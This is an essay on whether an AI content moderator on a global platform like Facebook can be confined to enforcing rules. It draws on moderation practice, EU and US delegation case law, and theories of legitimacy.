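# Whether an AI can be given a limited mandate over a global social platform without itself governing

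## How rules are made and applied on a global platform

Content moderation is the work of finding posts that break the law or a platform's own rules and acting on them. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) quotes the definition in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on the duties of online platforms. The definition covers both automated and human work, and its measures range from demoting a post or cutting off its income to removing it or closing the author's account. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was itself called Facebook until 2021, says it detects, reviews and acts on millions of pieces of content every day.

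People used to make most content moderation decisions, and software sorted their queues. AI systems now make many of these decisions under rules that people write. Such a system may only apply the rules or may end up making some of them, depending on what happens between publishing a rule and removing a post, and users see very little of that process.

### One post, from rule to appeal

A manual for Facebook's moderators that leaked from oDesk, an outsourcing firm, includes the example of a post in which a user announces that he is going to stab Lisa H. at the frat party. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) draws on this manual and on interviews with moderators and former executives to reconstruct how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter policed speech. The manual was oDesk's approximation of Facebook's rules, not the original, and Klonick's account describes practice up to about 2018.

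A platform's policy staff write the public rules, which Facebook calls Community Standards. At Facebook the private rules came first. Early moderators had about one page of things to delete, and one of them, Charlotte Willner, remembered the bulk of her training as "Feel bad? Take it down". In 2009 her colleague Dave Willner wrote most of a replacement of roughly 15,000 words, and the public Community Standards later drew on it. Lawyers would call this a move from standards to rules. A standard leaves a judgement to whoever applies it (don't drive too fast), while a rule states in advance which facts decide the outcome (don't drive above sixty-five miles an hour). Dave Willner wanted rules because forty college students asked to delete all racist speech would not agree on what is racist. Rules make decisions more consistent, but they catch some harmless posts and miss some harmful ones. Software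 had no real part in this drafting.

**Internal guidance.** A public ban on threats doesn't settle whether the words about Lisa H. are a threat or a bad joke. Facebook's internal guidance used a test of four details: time, place, method and target. Facebook removed a post if it had any three of them. The post about Lisa H. has a method, a target and a place, so it met the test. By contrast, the manual classed a promise to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve as not credible.

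Policy staff revise this layer much more often than the public text, and it can contain choices that a reader of the public text would not guess. For example, in a case about Meta's policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, the company told its Oversight Board that it removes a post by default when the user's intention is unclear. *Facebook v. Sullivan* (Klonick and Kadri, 2019) described Facebook's plan to create the Board as a way to give users due process over the company's decisions on speech and to open up its policy-making.

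Where the guidance gave a general standard, moderators decided for themselves what it covered. A team in India had a list of observable features that made a picture too sexual, followed by a general instruction to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. A former Facebook policy manager told Klonick that within a day or two the team was removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing. Headquarters counted those removals as errors, but for a short while the team's interpretation was in effect the rule. Software at this stage mostly helps reviewers look things up. Meta lists a search function, pop-up definitions and a tool that highlights slurs by region.

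**Detection.** Users report the post, or software flags it. The older software only recognises material that people have already judged. PhotoDNA, which detects known images of child sexual abuse, converts a picture to greyscale, divides it into a grid and gives each square a number. The resulting signature, or hash, survives alterations to the picture, so a platform can check an upload against some 720,000 known images before it appears. A newly written threat has no known match, so platforms long relied on users to report such posts. Around 2016, Facebook's users sent over a million reports a day, most of them about posts that broke no rule. Models that estimate whether a new post breaks a rule came later.

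Software also sorts the review queue. Meta ranks cases by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to violate a policy, so a stabbing threat should reach a reviewer before an insult.

**Classification.** For years, people judged whether a post broke a rule. In Klonick's account, outsourced reviewers in countries such as India and the Philippines could confirm a violation, reject the report or escalate the case. Their supervisors handled escalated cases, imminent threats and posts on which reviewers had disagreed. Lawyers and policy staff at headquarters were above the supervisors. Software now reviews content first. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, updated in November 2024, AI removes a large amount of content, often before anyone sees it, and thousands of reviewers handle what it misses or cannot settle.

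**Sanction.** When a post breaks a rule, the platform still has to choose a penalty. It can remove the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, put a label or warning screen on it, or suspend the account. YouTube's reviewers had four options: approve a video, restrict it to adults, remove it without penalty, or remove it with a strike against the uploader. At Facebook, two removals within a certain period might lead to a one-day suspension, and further removals to a permanent ban. People designed these penalties, and software now does much of the work of applying them. Meta (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to reviewers.

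A user whose post is found to break the rules gets a notice. Facebook's notice used to say that the post did not follow the Community Standards and invite the user to read them. Meta told the Oversight Board that moderators need not record their reasons beyond classifying the violation, so there was often no fuller reason to give. The DSA requires platforms to notify users of such decisions, and Wisniak lists writing fuller, case-by-case explanations among the jobs that language models might take on.

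**Appeal.** When Klonick wrote, platform staff decided appeals. Facebook accepted them only for whole profiles and pages, YouTube also accepted them for single videos, and Twitter accepted them for any penalty. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act now gives users the right to complain to the platform about any of these sanctions.

### Classifiers and language models

Two kinds of AI can judge posts, and the rule shapes their judgments in different ways. A classifier is a model that engineers train on thousands of posts that reviewers have already labelled as violating or permitted. For each new post, it returns a score that estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. It never uses the text of the rule. Most moderation models, Wisniak notes, learn from people's labels rather than from the policy, and this extra step introduces inconsistencies. If the team in India had supplied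 the labels, the classifier would have learnt to remove posts showing kissing. If the platform changes the rule, its engineers need new labels and must retrain the classifier.

A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, can take the rule itself as input. The platform writes a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, that contains the policy and asks the model to judge the post under it. Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's rulebook in 2009, now works on this approach. Willner (2026) explains in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that an operator who finds a flaw can revise the written policy instead of retraining a model. He reports that his system produced a filter for requests to undress real people in photographs in about an hour. However, he co-founded the company that develops the system and had tried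 the filter on only one set of examples from X, so its accuracy is less well established than how quickly it was made.

In practice the two routes can be combined. At Meta, language models took over roughly half of the review requests that would have gone to people in 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The models learnt from reviewers' past decisions, much as a classifier does.

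A score has no effect until somebody picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts. A false positive is a permitted post that the system acts on, for instance the line about Lisa H. in a review of a slasher film. A false negative is a violating post that it leaves alone. With the same model, a higher threshold generally means fewer false positives and more false negatives, and a lower one means the reverse. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a simple arrangement of this kind: where the system is near-certain of a violation it may remove the post, and where it is less certain it puts the post in a queue for people. (A language model may return a bare verdict with no score. The strictness then sits in the wording of the prompt.)

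The confidence threshold at which a filter removes content is a technical setting that matters as much as many rules do. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Meta loosened several policies at the same time, but the higher threshold could change what stayed up across its platforms even if no policy had been edited.

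### Why platforms automate

In April 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, asked platforms to treat the automated moderation they were adopting in the pandemic as temporary, but they kept it. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), published by EFF, says the question is now under what conditions companies will use AI to moderate, not whether they will. This concession carries some weight because EFF is still a critic. It holds that these systems remove too much and work worst for marginalised groups, though it grants that they spare people from looking at horrific material for low pay. In the second part of the series, EFF adds that software can process content at a scale that people never could.

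Klonick's figures give a rough idea of how much human moderators can review. Facebook announced 3,000 extra moderators in 2017, an increase of two-thirds, which implies a force of about 7,500. A million reports a day comes to some 130 for each moderator, a heavy but possible load. Reviewing everything users post is a different task. By May 2011, fifteen years ago, users were already uploading 48 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Watching all of it would have required 2,880 people at any moment, or more than 8,600 working eight-hour shifts with no days off.

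Scale makes automation unavoidable for detection. It is much less clear that the later steps need it, because they involve far fewer cases. EFF similarly recommends that automated tools flag and rank content and help moderators without replacing them, that people decide appeals, and that lawmakers not mandate automated moderation.

The number of legal systems adds to the work. At YouTube, company lawyers decided whether a video broke a country's law, and software then blocked it for viewers there, a practice called geoblocking. Facebook preferred a single global rulebook because its users meet in shared spaces. Willner asked whose rules apply if a Greek user insults Atatürk and a Turkish user reports it. At this volume, no workforce could check every post by hand against the law of every country where someone might read it.

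Still, platforms seem to vary their moderation decisions rather little between territories. In *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), Papaevangelou and Votta analysed more than 400 million statements of reasons, the records of individual moderation decisions that platforms file under the DSA. According to a summary by AlgoSoc, their research programme, over 99 per cent of decisions applied uniformly across the EU and the wider European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X varied their decisions by territory to a meaningful degree. Having to moderate across many jurisdictions is a good reason to want automation, but most platforms have used it to enforce the same rules everywhere.

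Uniform enforcement does not produce uniform errors. EFF cites internal documents, which the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked, on Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content: they wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 per cent of the time. (The figure presumably describes the share of deletions that were mistaken, since Meta plainly did not delete three-quarters of all peaceful Arabic posts.)

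### Delegation by a body that already governs

Klonick argues more broadly that platforms are private governors of speech. She considered three analogies that American courts had used (the company town that must respect free speech like a state, the broadcaster and the newspaper editor) and found that none fitted. Platforms process what strangers submit, rather than commissioning and selecting material as an editor does. Their moderation looked more like a legal system, with a central body, a settled set of rules, procedures for applying them before and after publication, and regular amendment under pressure from governments, the press, civil-society groups and the flow of new cases.

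Nobody elected these governors, and some people can put more pressure on them than others. In 2016 Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack when a Norwegian author posted it, and again when a newspaper editor and the prime minister did. Within hours of the editor's front-page protest, the company promised to rewrite the rule. It had probably removed the same picture thousands of times before, when less prominent users posted it. Klonick argues that platforms do have good reasons to listen to users, since they lose money when users find a site too offensive or too strict, and she records cases in which platforms resisted governments. But a user without fame or allies can do little except leave.

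Her account of motives is open to doubt, because much of her evidence for it comes from people who built the systems and had reason to think well of them. Her claim that platforms govern is stronger, because it rests on how the process works, and the leaked manuals support her description of that process.

An AI moderator therefore receives a share of the private power over speech that a company already holds. The company is the principal, which means that it grants the power and can change or withdraw it. The mandate is the terms of that grant, which set out what the AI may decide, under which rules, with which sanctions and until when. Klonick wrote in 2018 that algorithms do not decide for themselves which kind of content to block. That was true of software that matched uploads against a list. It is less clearly true of a language model whose prompt bans credible threats but leaves out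 the four-part test, because the model's judgements will then amount to a test that nobody at the company chose.

Rule-making means deciding in general terms what will be allowed in future cases. Enforcement means applying an existing rule to a particular post or account. Human moderators were supposed to only enforce rules, but when the subject was kissing, they did not manage to keep to that for two days. Can the AI's share of these decisions be limited to enforcement?

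## Deciding whether a delegate governs

Whether an AI moderator can keep to enforcement depends on what counts as governing, on which there are at least three competing views. Suppose the language model whose prompt omits Facebook's four-part test for credible threats removes the post about Lisa H. On the instrument view, the company removed the post and the model was its tool. On the discretion view, the model decided what a credible threat is, because nobody else had. On the effects view, users can no longer joke about stabbing people, and whatever reliably stops them governs them, so it hardly matters who did the interpreting.

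### The instrument view

On this view, a tool carries out its owner's will, and only the owner can answer for the result. Answering for a decision means giving reasons for it, accepting blame or a penalty, and repairing the harm. A company can do all of this. A model can produce text that reads like a reason, but a court cannot usefully fine it. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) conclude in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that models should only assist people who decide, because users should be able to contest moderation decisions and language models cannot take responsibility for them.

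The instrument view is attractive mainly because it stops a company from blaming its software. If Meta could disown a removal because an algorithm made it, Meta would keep its power over removals without the duty to explain them.

But one party can be responsible for a choice that another made. An employer usually has to pay for the damage that a delivery driver causes on the job, even though the driver chose how fast to take the corner. Meta can likewise be fully responsible for a removal even if nobody at Meta ever decided what the rule meant for posts of that kind. Neumann and colleagues' advice to confine a model to assisting people seems to depend on this distinction, because there would be little reason for it if the model's output only ever expressed what those people had already decided.

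It can also be unclear whose instructions the tool follows. A platform may build its moderator on a model that another company developed. Neumann and colleagues describe how such a model follows a "prompt stack", layers of instructions in which the developer's rank above the platform's. The platform's moderation policy is then one instruction in a hierarchy that the developer controls.

### The discretion view

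The discretion view starts from the limits of language. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that they have a core of clear cases and a fringe where it is unclear whether they apply. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart gave two reasons why better drafting can't remove the fringe. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Those who wrote the ban wanted a quiet park, but they never considered how much quiet they would give up to let children use toy cars. Whoever rules on the toy car has to make that choice for them. Hart thought that courts in this position make law, much as an agency does when it fills in a broad statute.

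How much a directive leaves open depends on its wording. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) reviews the legal literature on this point and treats rules and standards as two ends of a continuum. The wording divides power between the people who write a directive and the people who apply it, and it also changes what applying the directive involves. Someone who applies a rule sorts facts into categories, while someone who applies a standard weighs competing considerations and usually has more to explain afterwards.

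Facebook's written policies alone cannot show whether an AI that enforces them governs. Keydar and colleagues find that the company's hate-speech policy grew steadily more rule-like, at least until 2025, while enforcement by AI seems to work more like a standard (they call what the models apply "rules by the millions"). If they are right, someone reading the policy would underestimate how much the model determines.

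In this section, a delegate makes a "choice" when the outcome depends on the delegate and not only on the rule. This does not require a model to have intentions. Suppose a platform gives two models the same policy and the same post, and one removes the post while the other leaves it up. The policy was identical, so the difference came from the models. One of them may have misread a clear rule, so somebody has to look at the disagreements before counting them as questions the policy leaves open.

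One strong objection to the discretion view is that it would count almost every delegate as governing, because applying a rule nearly always involves some choice. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made this point in his concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), quoting an earlier remark of the Court that a "certain degree of discretion, and thus of lawmaking," is part of most executive action. A definition that makes every clerk a legislator is not useful. The natural fix is to ask how much the delegate decides, and whether its decision applies to one case or to every similar case.

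The other objection comes from Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, who held that a judge who runs out of rules is still bound to weigh principles. He thought there is normally a right answer, which the judge finds rather than makes. That may be true of a mature legal system, but it is harder to believe of a platform's policy, which a company's staff can rewrite next month for commercial reasons. Even if a right answer exists, someone must have the authority to declare it when users and a model disagree about what counts as a credible threat.

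### The effects view

Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, made the phrase "code is law" famous in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He identified four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. He used "architecture" to mean the built features of a place, which online include its software. Law mostly threatens a penalty afterwards, so a driver can break the speed limit and pay the fine. Architecture acts immediately, even on people who have never heard of it. If a filter blocks a picture from being uploaded, the user can't post it anyway and accept the consequences.

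The effects view covers cases that the discretion view misses. For example, Meta raised its removal threshold in January 2025 without reinterpreting any rule. The effects view also covers mistakes. Meta's wrongful deletions of nonviolent Arabic posts give people who write in Arabic a reason to avoid certain words, even if the policy permits them. For those users, this works like a rule, although nobody interpreted a rule to produce it.

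However, the effects view is too broad as a definition of governing. A speed bump slows cars more reliably than a road sign does, but the council that installed the bump governs the street, not the bump itself. Lessig made a similar point when he argued that because software regulates people, they should care about who writes it and which values the writers build in. The size of an effect is a good guide to how much supervision a delegate needs, but it does not reliably show whether the delegate or the principal chose the effect. Someone drafting a mandate has to know who chose it in order to know what to change.

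The discretion view is the most useful of the three for drafting a mandate, provided two points are added. First, the instrument view is right that the company must answer for the outcome even when the model settled the question. Second, the mandate should also cover thresholds and consistent patterns of error.

### What American courts have asked of Congress and the agencies

Legislatures have long handed decisions to bodies that nobody elected, so judges have had to say when a delegate is still subordinate.

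In *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), a tariff case, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may give discretion to the executive branch if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Court now interprets this to mean that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority.

*Consumers' Research* is a recent example of how much discretion can pass this test. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, to collect contributions from carriers to subsidise service for low-income and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The statute set no cap on the contributions and required only that they be "sufficient". In the first quarter of 2022 the charge came to 25.2 per cent of each carrier's projected revenue from the services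 concerned.

The majority held that this word set both a floor and a ceiling, because the statute also defined what the money was for. The FCC could subsidise a service only if it was essential, affordable and already in use by a substantial majority of residential customers. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented. SCOTUSblog reports that he thought the statute was closer to a "blank check", since the amount collected had varied widely over the years, and that he questioned whether the intelligible-principle test works at all.

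Both sides agreed that Congress has to make the basic choice, but they disagreed about whether a stated purpose can limit a delegate as a number would. A platform's drafters face the same question when they decide whether to tell a model to remove "harmful" posts, give it a purpose with listed exceptions, or give it the four-part test. The majority's reasoning suggests that a purpose can be enough when the text around it rules things out, but "harmful" on its own rules out very little.

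A platform differs from Congress in what happens when the principal delegates too much. The American constitution reserves legislative power to Congress, and a carrier can ask a court to enforce that. Nothing comparable reserves the making of Facebook's rules to its policy staff, so a user cannot argue in court that the policy team has delegated too much of its job to a model.

### Meroni and short selling: Europe's two answers

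The European Court of Justice took a stricter position at first. In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, was short of ferrous scrap, and imported scrap cost more than scrap from the member countries. To keep the internal price down, the Community made all steel companies share the extra cost. Private-law agencies in Brussels ran the scheme and set the rate each company had to pay. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, did not pay, and the High Authority, the Community's executive, issued two enforceable demands. Meroni challenged both, complaining that it had not received enough information about how the agencies had calculated the sum and that their system discriminated against companies like itself.

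Patrin (2021), in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, examined the court's case file and found that the High Authority had first argued that it could not be responsible for what its delegates, the Brussels agencies, had decided. The instrument view is meant to rule out this excuse, which human officials used about other people long before moderation algorithms existed.

The Court annulled both demands in 1958, but it did not forbid delegation to private bodies. As Kozina, Martinić and Mihalić summarise the conditions, the delegator must expressly decide to delegate and cannot pass on powers it does not hold. The delegate may receive only clearly defined executive powers, and a court must be able to review their use strictly, against objective criteria that the delegator has set. The Court reasoned, in a passage reprinted in Patrin (2021), that a wide discretion "replaces the choices of the delegator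 by the choices of the delegate", and so transfers responsibility in fact. This is very nearly the discretion view, stated as law. The agencies fell far short of these conditions. According to Sven Giegold's *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014), the High Authority had no control over how they used their powers, and the Court had no jurisdiction over their acts.

Patrin argues that setting a contribution rate, though it sounds like bookkeeping, was nothing of the kind for the companies that had to pay. Meroni alleged to the Court that big Italian steel companies dominated the agencies. When engineers describe setting a moderation threshold as calibration, it can likewise be mistaken for a purely technical task.

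In *Romano* (1981) the Court went further and ruled, as Simoncini (2025) restates it, that agencies could not receive regulatory powers. Together the two judgments left agencies little room for real discretion, but the EU kept creating agencies that needed it.

The Court loosened its position in 2014. After the financial crisis, the EU had given the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) power to restrict short selling, the practice of selling shares one does not own in the hope that their price will fall. ESMA could bind market participants directly if it found a threat to the orderly functioning of markets or the stability of the financial system. The United Kingdom objected that this gave ESMA very wide discretion of a political kind. The objection is understandable, because no one can determine by measurement alone whether a falling market threatens stability.

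The judges upheld the power. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), they relied on a list of limits:

- ESMA could act only on a threat with cross-border implications, and only if no national authority had dealt with it adequately.
- It had to consider whether the measure would address the threat or help national authorities to monitor it, and whether it would do disproportionate harm to the market.
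- It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board and notify the national authorities.
- It had to review each measure at least every three months, so no measure could become permanent by neglect.
- The European Commission could specify further what counted as a threat.

On these facts the Court found ESMA's powers precisely delineated and open to judicial review. It also accepted that an agency may adopt acts of general application, which seems hard to reconcile with *Romano*. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) explains part of the change by noting that the EU's treaties now expressly let courts review what agencies do, and that the EU's legislature created ESMA, while the Brussels agencies had been private-law bodies. A note on Mondaq (2014) warned that the judgment could encourage the EU to transfer more powers to such bodies and limit oversight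 of them. Patrin thinks the judgment did not entirely settle what *Meroni* now requires.

A drafter can learn more from the 2014 ESMA judgment than from *Meroni* in 1958. Hart's argument suggests that any delegate applying a speech rule will have some discretion, so a strict reading of *Meroni* would forbid every kind of moderation, including by AI. Conditions like those on ESMA, however, can be written into a mandate. For example, a platform could let a model remove a new category of post only when a stated trigger occurs, require notice to the policy team, and make the power lapse after three months unless a person renews it.

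An independent court is harder for a platform to copy. In both European cases, judges independent of both the delegator and the delegate compared what the delegate did with the criteria. On a platform, the company writes the criteria, supervises the model and hears complaints first, and the law requires outside review only in some places. ESMA's limits would have meant much less if only its parent body could rule on whether it had kept to them.

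### A private company under an agency's control

The second half of *Consumers' Research* is an even closer parallel, because the delegate there was a private company. The FCC uses a not-for-profit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company, to run the subsidy fund. Each quarter the company adds up the revenue carriers expect, estimates what the programmes will cost, and sends both figures to the FCC, which uses them to set the charge. The challengers said the FCC had in effect let a private company set a tax.

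In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a replacement law under which boards of coal companies only proposed prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court allowed this arrangement because the boards worked under the agency's authority and surveillance.

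The U.S. Supreme Court found the Administrator's role comparable to the one it had upheld in *Sunshine*. The FCC appoints the Administrator's board and approves its budget. Under its governing rules, the Administrator "may not make policy", and anyone with a grievance can ask the FCC to decide the matter afresh. It calculates its revenue figure by simple addition. Estimating costs takes more skill, but the FCC's rules already fix who is eligible and how to calculate most subsidies. The Administrator must submit its cost figures at least sixty days before the quarter begins and its revenue figures at least thirty, and the FCC can revise them. Where the rules are unclear or do not address a situation, the Administrator must ask the FCC instead of resolving the problem itself. The Court mentions this duty only in a footnote, but it matters a good deal for AI moderation.

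The challengers replied that the FCC almost never changed the figures and was rubber-stamping them. The Court said it was enough that the figures could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given", so the legal question did not depend on how often the FCC changed them. Rare corrections might mean that nobody was checking the figures, that the two bodies had settled their differences informally beforehand, or that the task was so narrow that there was little to correct.

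Judges can perhaps be this relaxed about a handful of figures every quarter, which officials have weeks to read, but it would be a mistake to apply the same reasoning to a platform. An AI moderator's decisions to remove posts take effect at once instead of going to someone as recommendations, and no staff could approve millions of them a day beforehand. Such a system is more like ESMA, which acts on its own within limits, than like the Administrator. If the platform does have a person approve every verdict, but that person takes two seconds over each, the arrangement might satisfy the Court's test while still leaving nearly everything to the model's judgement.

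The doctrine has a bigger gap for this purpose. It exists to stop private parties from holding government power, and in *Carter Coal* the Court objected to private persons whose interests often conflict with those of the people they regulate. On a platform, the party that most resembles the coal producers is the company. A drafter can show that a model is perfectly subordinate to Meta and will have shown only that it is Meta that governs. (Even in America the doctrine is not secure. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but wrote separately to express scepticism about whether it is viable, as the law firm Venable (2025) reports.)

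### Human moderators also have discretion

One objection is that people have never merely applied rules either. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied officials who deal with the public directly, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. They have too many cases, too little time and rules that don't fit the person in front of them, so they develop shortcuts, such as sorting people into types and deciding which cases deserve effort. Lipsky argued that these routines are the policy, because they are what the public actually gets from the state. Facebook's reviewers in India made policy in this sense when they removed pictures of kissing for a day or two.

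The objection is right that a mandate cannot reasonably require an AI to exercise no discretion, since no human workforce has ever met that standard. But replacing human workers with an AI does change where discretion is exercised.

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how discretion over student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands moved from officials to system designers. Officials had once decided individual cases with forms and files. Later they filled in screens that guided them through each decision. Eventually computers settled most cases with no official involved, and the remaining staff designed the system or handled complaints. Discretion over single cases had largely gone, but the statutes had gaps, so the designers and programmers who turned them into software had to decide what their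 terms meant for everyone at once. Bovens and Zouridis worried that legislatures and courts had learnt to oversee the officials who decided cases but had no comparable habit of overseeing the designers.

Their account partly fits a moderation system, where the people who write the prompt, choose the threshold and pick the training examples act as system designers. But the programs that Bovens and Zouridis described ran on explicit conditions, so a patient lawyer could find the line of code that defined a student's income. With a language model, there may be no such line. Where the prompt leaves a term undefined, the answer comes from the model's training, and neither a reviewer nor a designer has chosen it.

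Automation also makes interpretations uniform. Suppose a thousand reviewers each judge 130 posts a day under one rule, and each independently has a one-in-twenty chance of misunderstanding it. On a typical day, about fifty reviewers get the rule wrong, and they misjudge at most 6,500 of the 130,000 posts. If one model with the same chance of misunderstanding the rule judges all the posts, the average number judged under a wrong rule is the same, but on any given day that number is either zero or 130,000. A user who meets a reviewer's misreading may do better with the next reviewer, whereas a model's misreading acts as the rule for every user for as long as it lasts.

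A platform can also correct a model everywhere with one change, provided that somebody notices the mistake, while fifty confused reviewers are hard to find and have to be retrained one by one. So the case for treating AI discretion differently is that each answer spreads and fewer people are in a position to object along the way, not that AI has more discretion than people do.

### A four-question test

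The following test is this report's synthesis of the arguments and judgments above. It is not a legal standard, and no court has adopted it.

1. Does the delegate settle questions that the rule leaves open?
2. Do its answers carry over to later cases?
3. Can the principal see those answers and reverse them?
4. Can the delegate alter its own mandate?

A delegate that settles no open questions is only enforcing rules, however large its effects. If it settles open questions and its answers apply to later cases, it is making rules, however its contract or prompt describes this. It can still do so as a subordinate, as ESMA does, if the principal can see and undo the rules it makes. If the principal can't, the delegate has become a governance actor, meaning that its own choices, and not only its principal's, determine what others may do. The worst case is a delegate that can alter its mandate,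 because it can remove the limits that the rest of this assessment depends on.

The answer to the third question should be no if, in practice, nobody has the time or information to use the right to reverse decisions. On this point, the test is deliberately stricter than the Supreme Court was about rubber-stamping. The fourth question covers indirect changes as well as systems that edit their own instructions. If a platform trains next year's model on this year's automated decisions without a person checking them, the current model's interpretations become part of its successor's brief.

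A speed camera is an easy case of a delegate that does not govern. The limit is 50 miles an hour, the camera measures 57, and a fine goes to the address that matches the number plate. The camera settles no open question about how fast is too fast. The driver can contest the reading, the authority can recalibrate the device, and the camera cannot lower the limit. Drivers brake when they see it, so it changes behaviour more than most police officers do, but it still does not govern. However, somebody decided how far above the limit a car must be before the camera takes a picture. If that margin is three miles an hour, drivers actually face a limit of 53, and whoever set the margin made that rule. The authority may have set it in a published decision. If a technician chose it during installation and told nobody, the technician has been legislating, which is the kind of thing Bovens and Zouridis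 were worried about.

An officer who judges whether driving was reckless makes a little law for one driver but remains a subordinate. When a car passes a school at 45 in heavy rain as the children are leaving, the statute leaves open whether that is reckless, so the officer has to decide. Her decision has little effect on later cases, because another officer may judge the next car differently and no court has to follow her. After hearing her reasons, a prosecutor can drop the charge and a judge can reject it. She cannot rewrite the statute. If her whole station comes to treat 45 in the rain as reckless, her decision has started to affect later cases, and her superiors have a local rule to approve or forbid.

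Suppose the authority replaces every officer with one model that watches the roads through cameras and fines the drivers it classes as reckless. The statute is unchanged, and the model has no more power over any single driver than an officer had. But if the model classes driving at 45 in the rain as reckless, it does so on every road from the first day, and a driver who successfully contests a fine doesn't change that for anyone else. To keep this delegate subordinate, the authority would have to review the pattern of fines as well as individual appeals, work out what rule the model was in effect applying, and be able to replace that rule with its own.

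## Establishing who has the right to make the rules

Even if the road authority keeps its camera model fully subordinate, a driver can still ask what gives the authority the right to decide what counts as reckless. The usual answer is that the authority acts under a traffic statute passed by a legislature the driver could vote for. A Facebook user who asks the same question about the ban on credible threats can only be told that Meta's staff wrote it.

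This answer would be the same even if a model applied the ban perfectly. *Meroni* held that a delegator cannot pass on powers it does not have, and the same is true of the right to use them. An AI moderator has no more authority over users than Meta has, and the extent of Meta's authority is disputed.

"Legitimacy" has two senses here. In the normative sense, a power is legitimate if whoever holds it has a right to it. In the descriptive sense, it is legitimate if the people subject to it accept it as rightful. Surveys can measure only the second, which is called "perceived legitimacy" below. A power can be legitimate in one sense but not the other, because people sometimes accept rulers who have no right to rule and reject ones who do.

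In *Lecture I*, the political philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) asks three questions of anyone who holds power over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and who they are to have it. On the last, he argues that authority to govern has to come from the governed community through democratic procedures. He thinks the decisions of Meta's Oversight Board often seem reasonable and its procedure impeccable, but that it lacks authority to govern because Facebook decided on its own to create it. An AI moderator has the same problem. Lazar adds that when AI companies advertise how well they have aligned their models with human values, they address at best the first of his questions.

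Authority also affects how much blame a mistake deserves. Every moderator, human or AI, will remove some posts that should have stayed up. Lazar argues that people who have authorised someone to govern them have partly accepted the risk of honest mistakes, provided the governor takes care. A company that appointed itself to govern cannot use this defence.

A platform could reply that its users agreed to the rules when they accepted the terms of service, and that anyone who dislikes the rules can leave. This reply has some force. Nobody thinks a newspaper needs a vote before it rejects a letter, and Lazar accepts that people can have unilateral authority within a domain that is properly theirs. But whether a platform is such a domain is disputed, and Lazar thinks those who shape relations between other people, as platforms do, must meet higher standards. Leaving is also a weak remedy, since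 users who quit Facebook cannot take their neighbourhood group with them.

But there is no democratic procedure through which everyone on Facebook could authorise anyone to make the rules. Applied strictly, Lazar's standard is one that every global platform fails, however it is run, so it doesn't help a drafter tell a better mandate from a worse one.

### Public input, fair procedure and good results

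Scholars of the European Union draw finer distinctions about legitimacy, because the EU also makes rules for people in many countries who are far removed from the process. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and from governments responding to them, and output legitimacy comes from policies that work. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput", the quality of the process between input and output. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by whether decision-makers are accountable and whether the process is transparent, inclusive and open to civil society.

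Participation, good results and good procedure differ in how far they can make up for one another. According to Scharpf, good results can make up for a lack of participation, and people may put up with bad results from a policy they voted for. Schmidt and Wood argue that good procedure can't make up for a lack of participation or good results, but that bad procedure, such as a rigged vote count, can discredit both.

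Input legitimacy is the hardest of these for a global platform to obtain. If Facebook gave every user a vote on its rules, users in India could outvote those in Norway on what Norwegians may say to each other. The platform could instead follow each country's law. Where voters choose the legislature, this gives the platform some of the legislature's input legitimacy. But it also makes the platform an instrument of governments that use speech laws against their opponents, and it doesn't settle which country's law applies when a Greek user insults Atatürk in front of a Turkish one.

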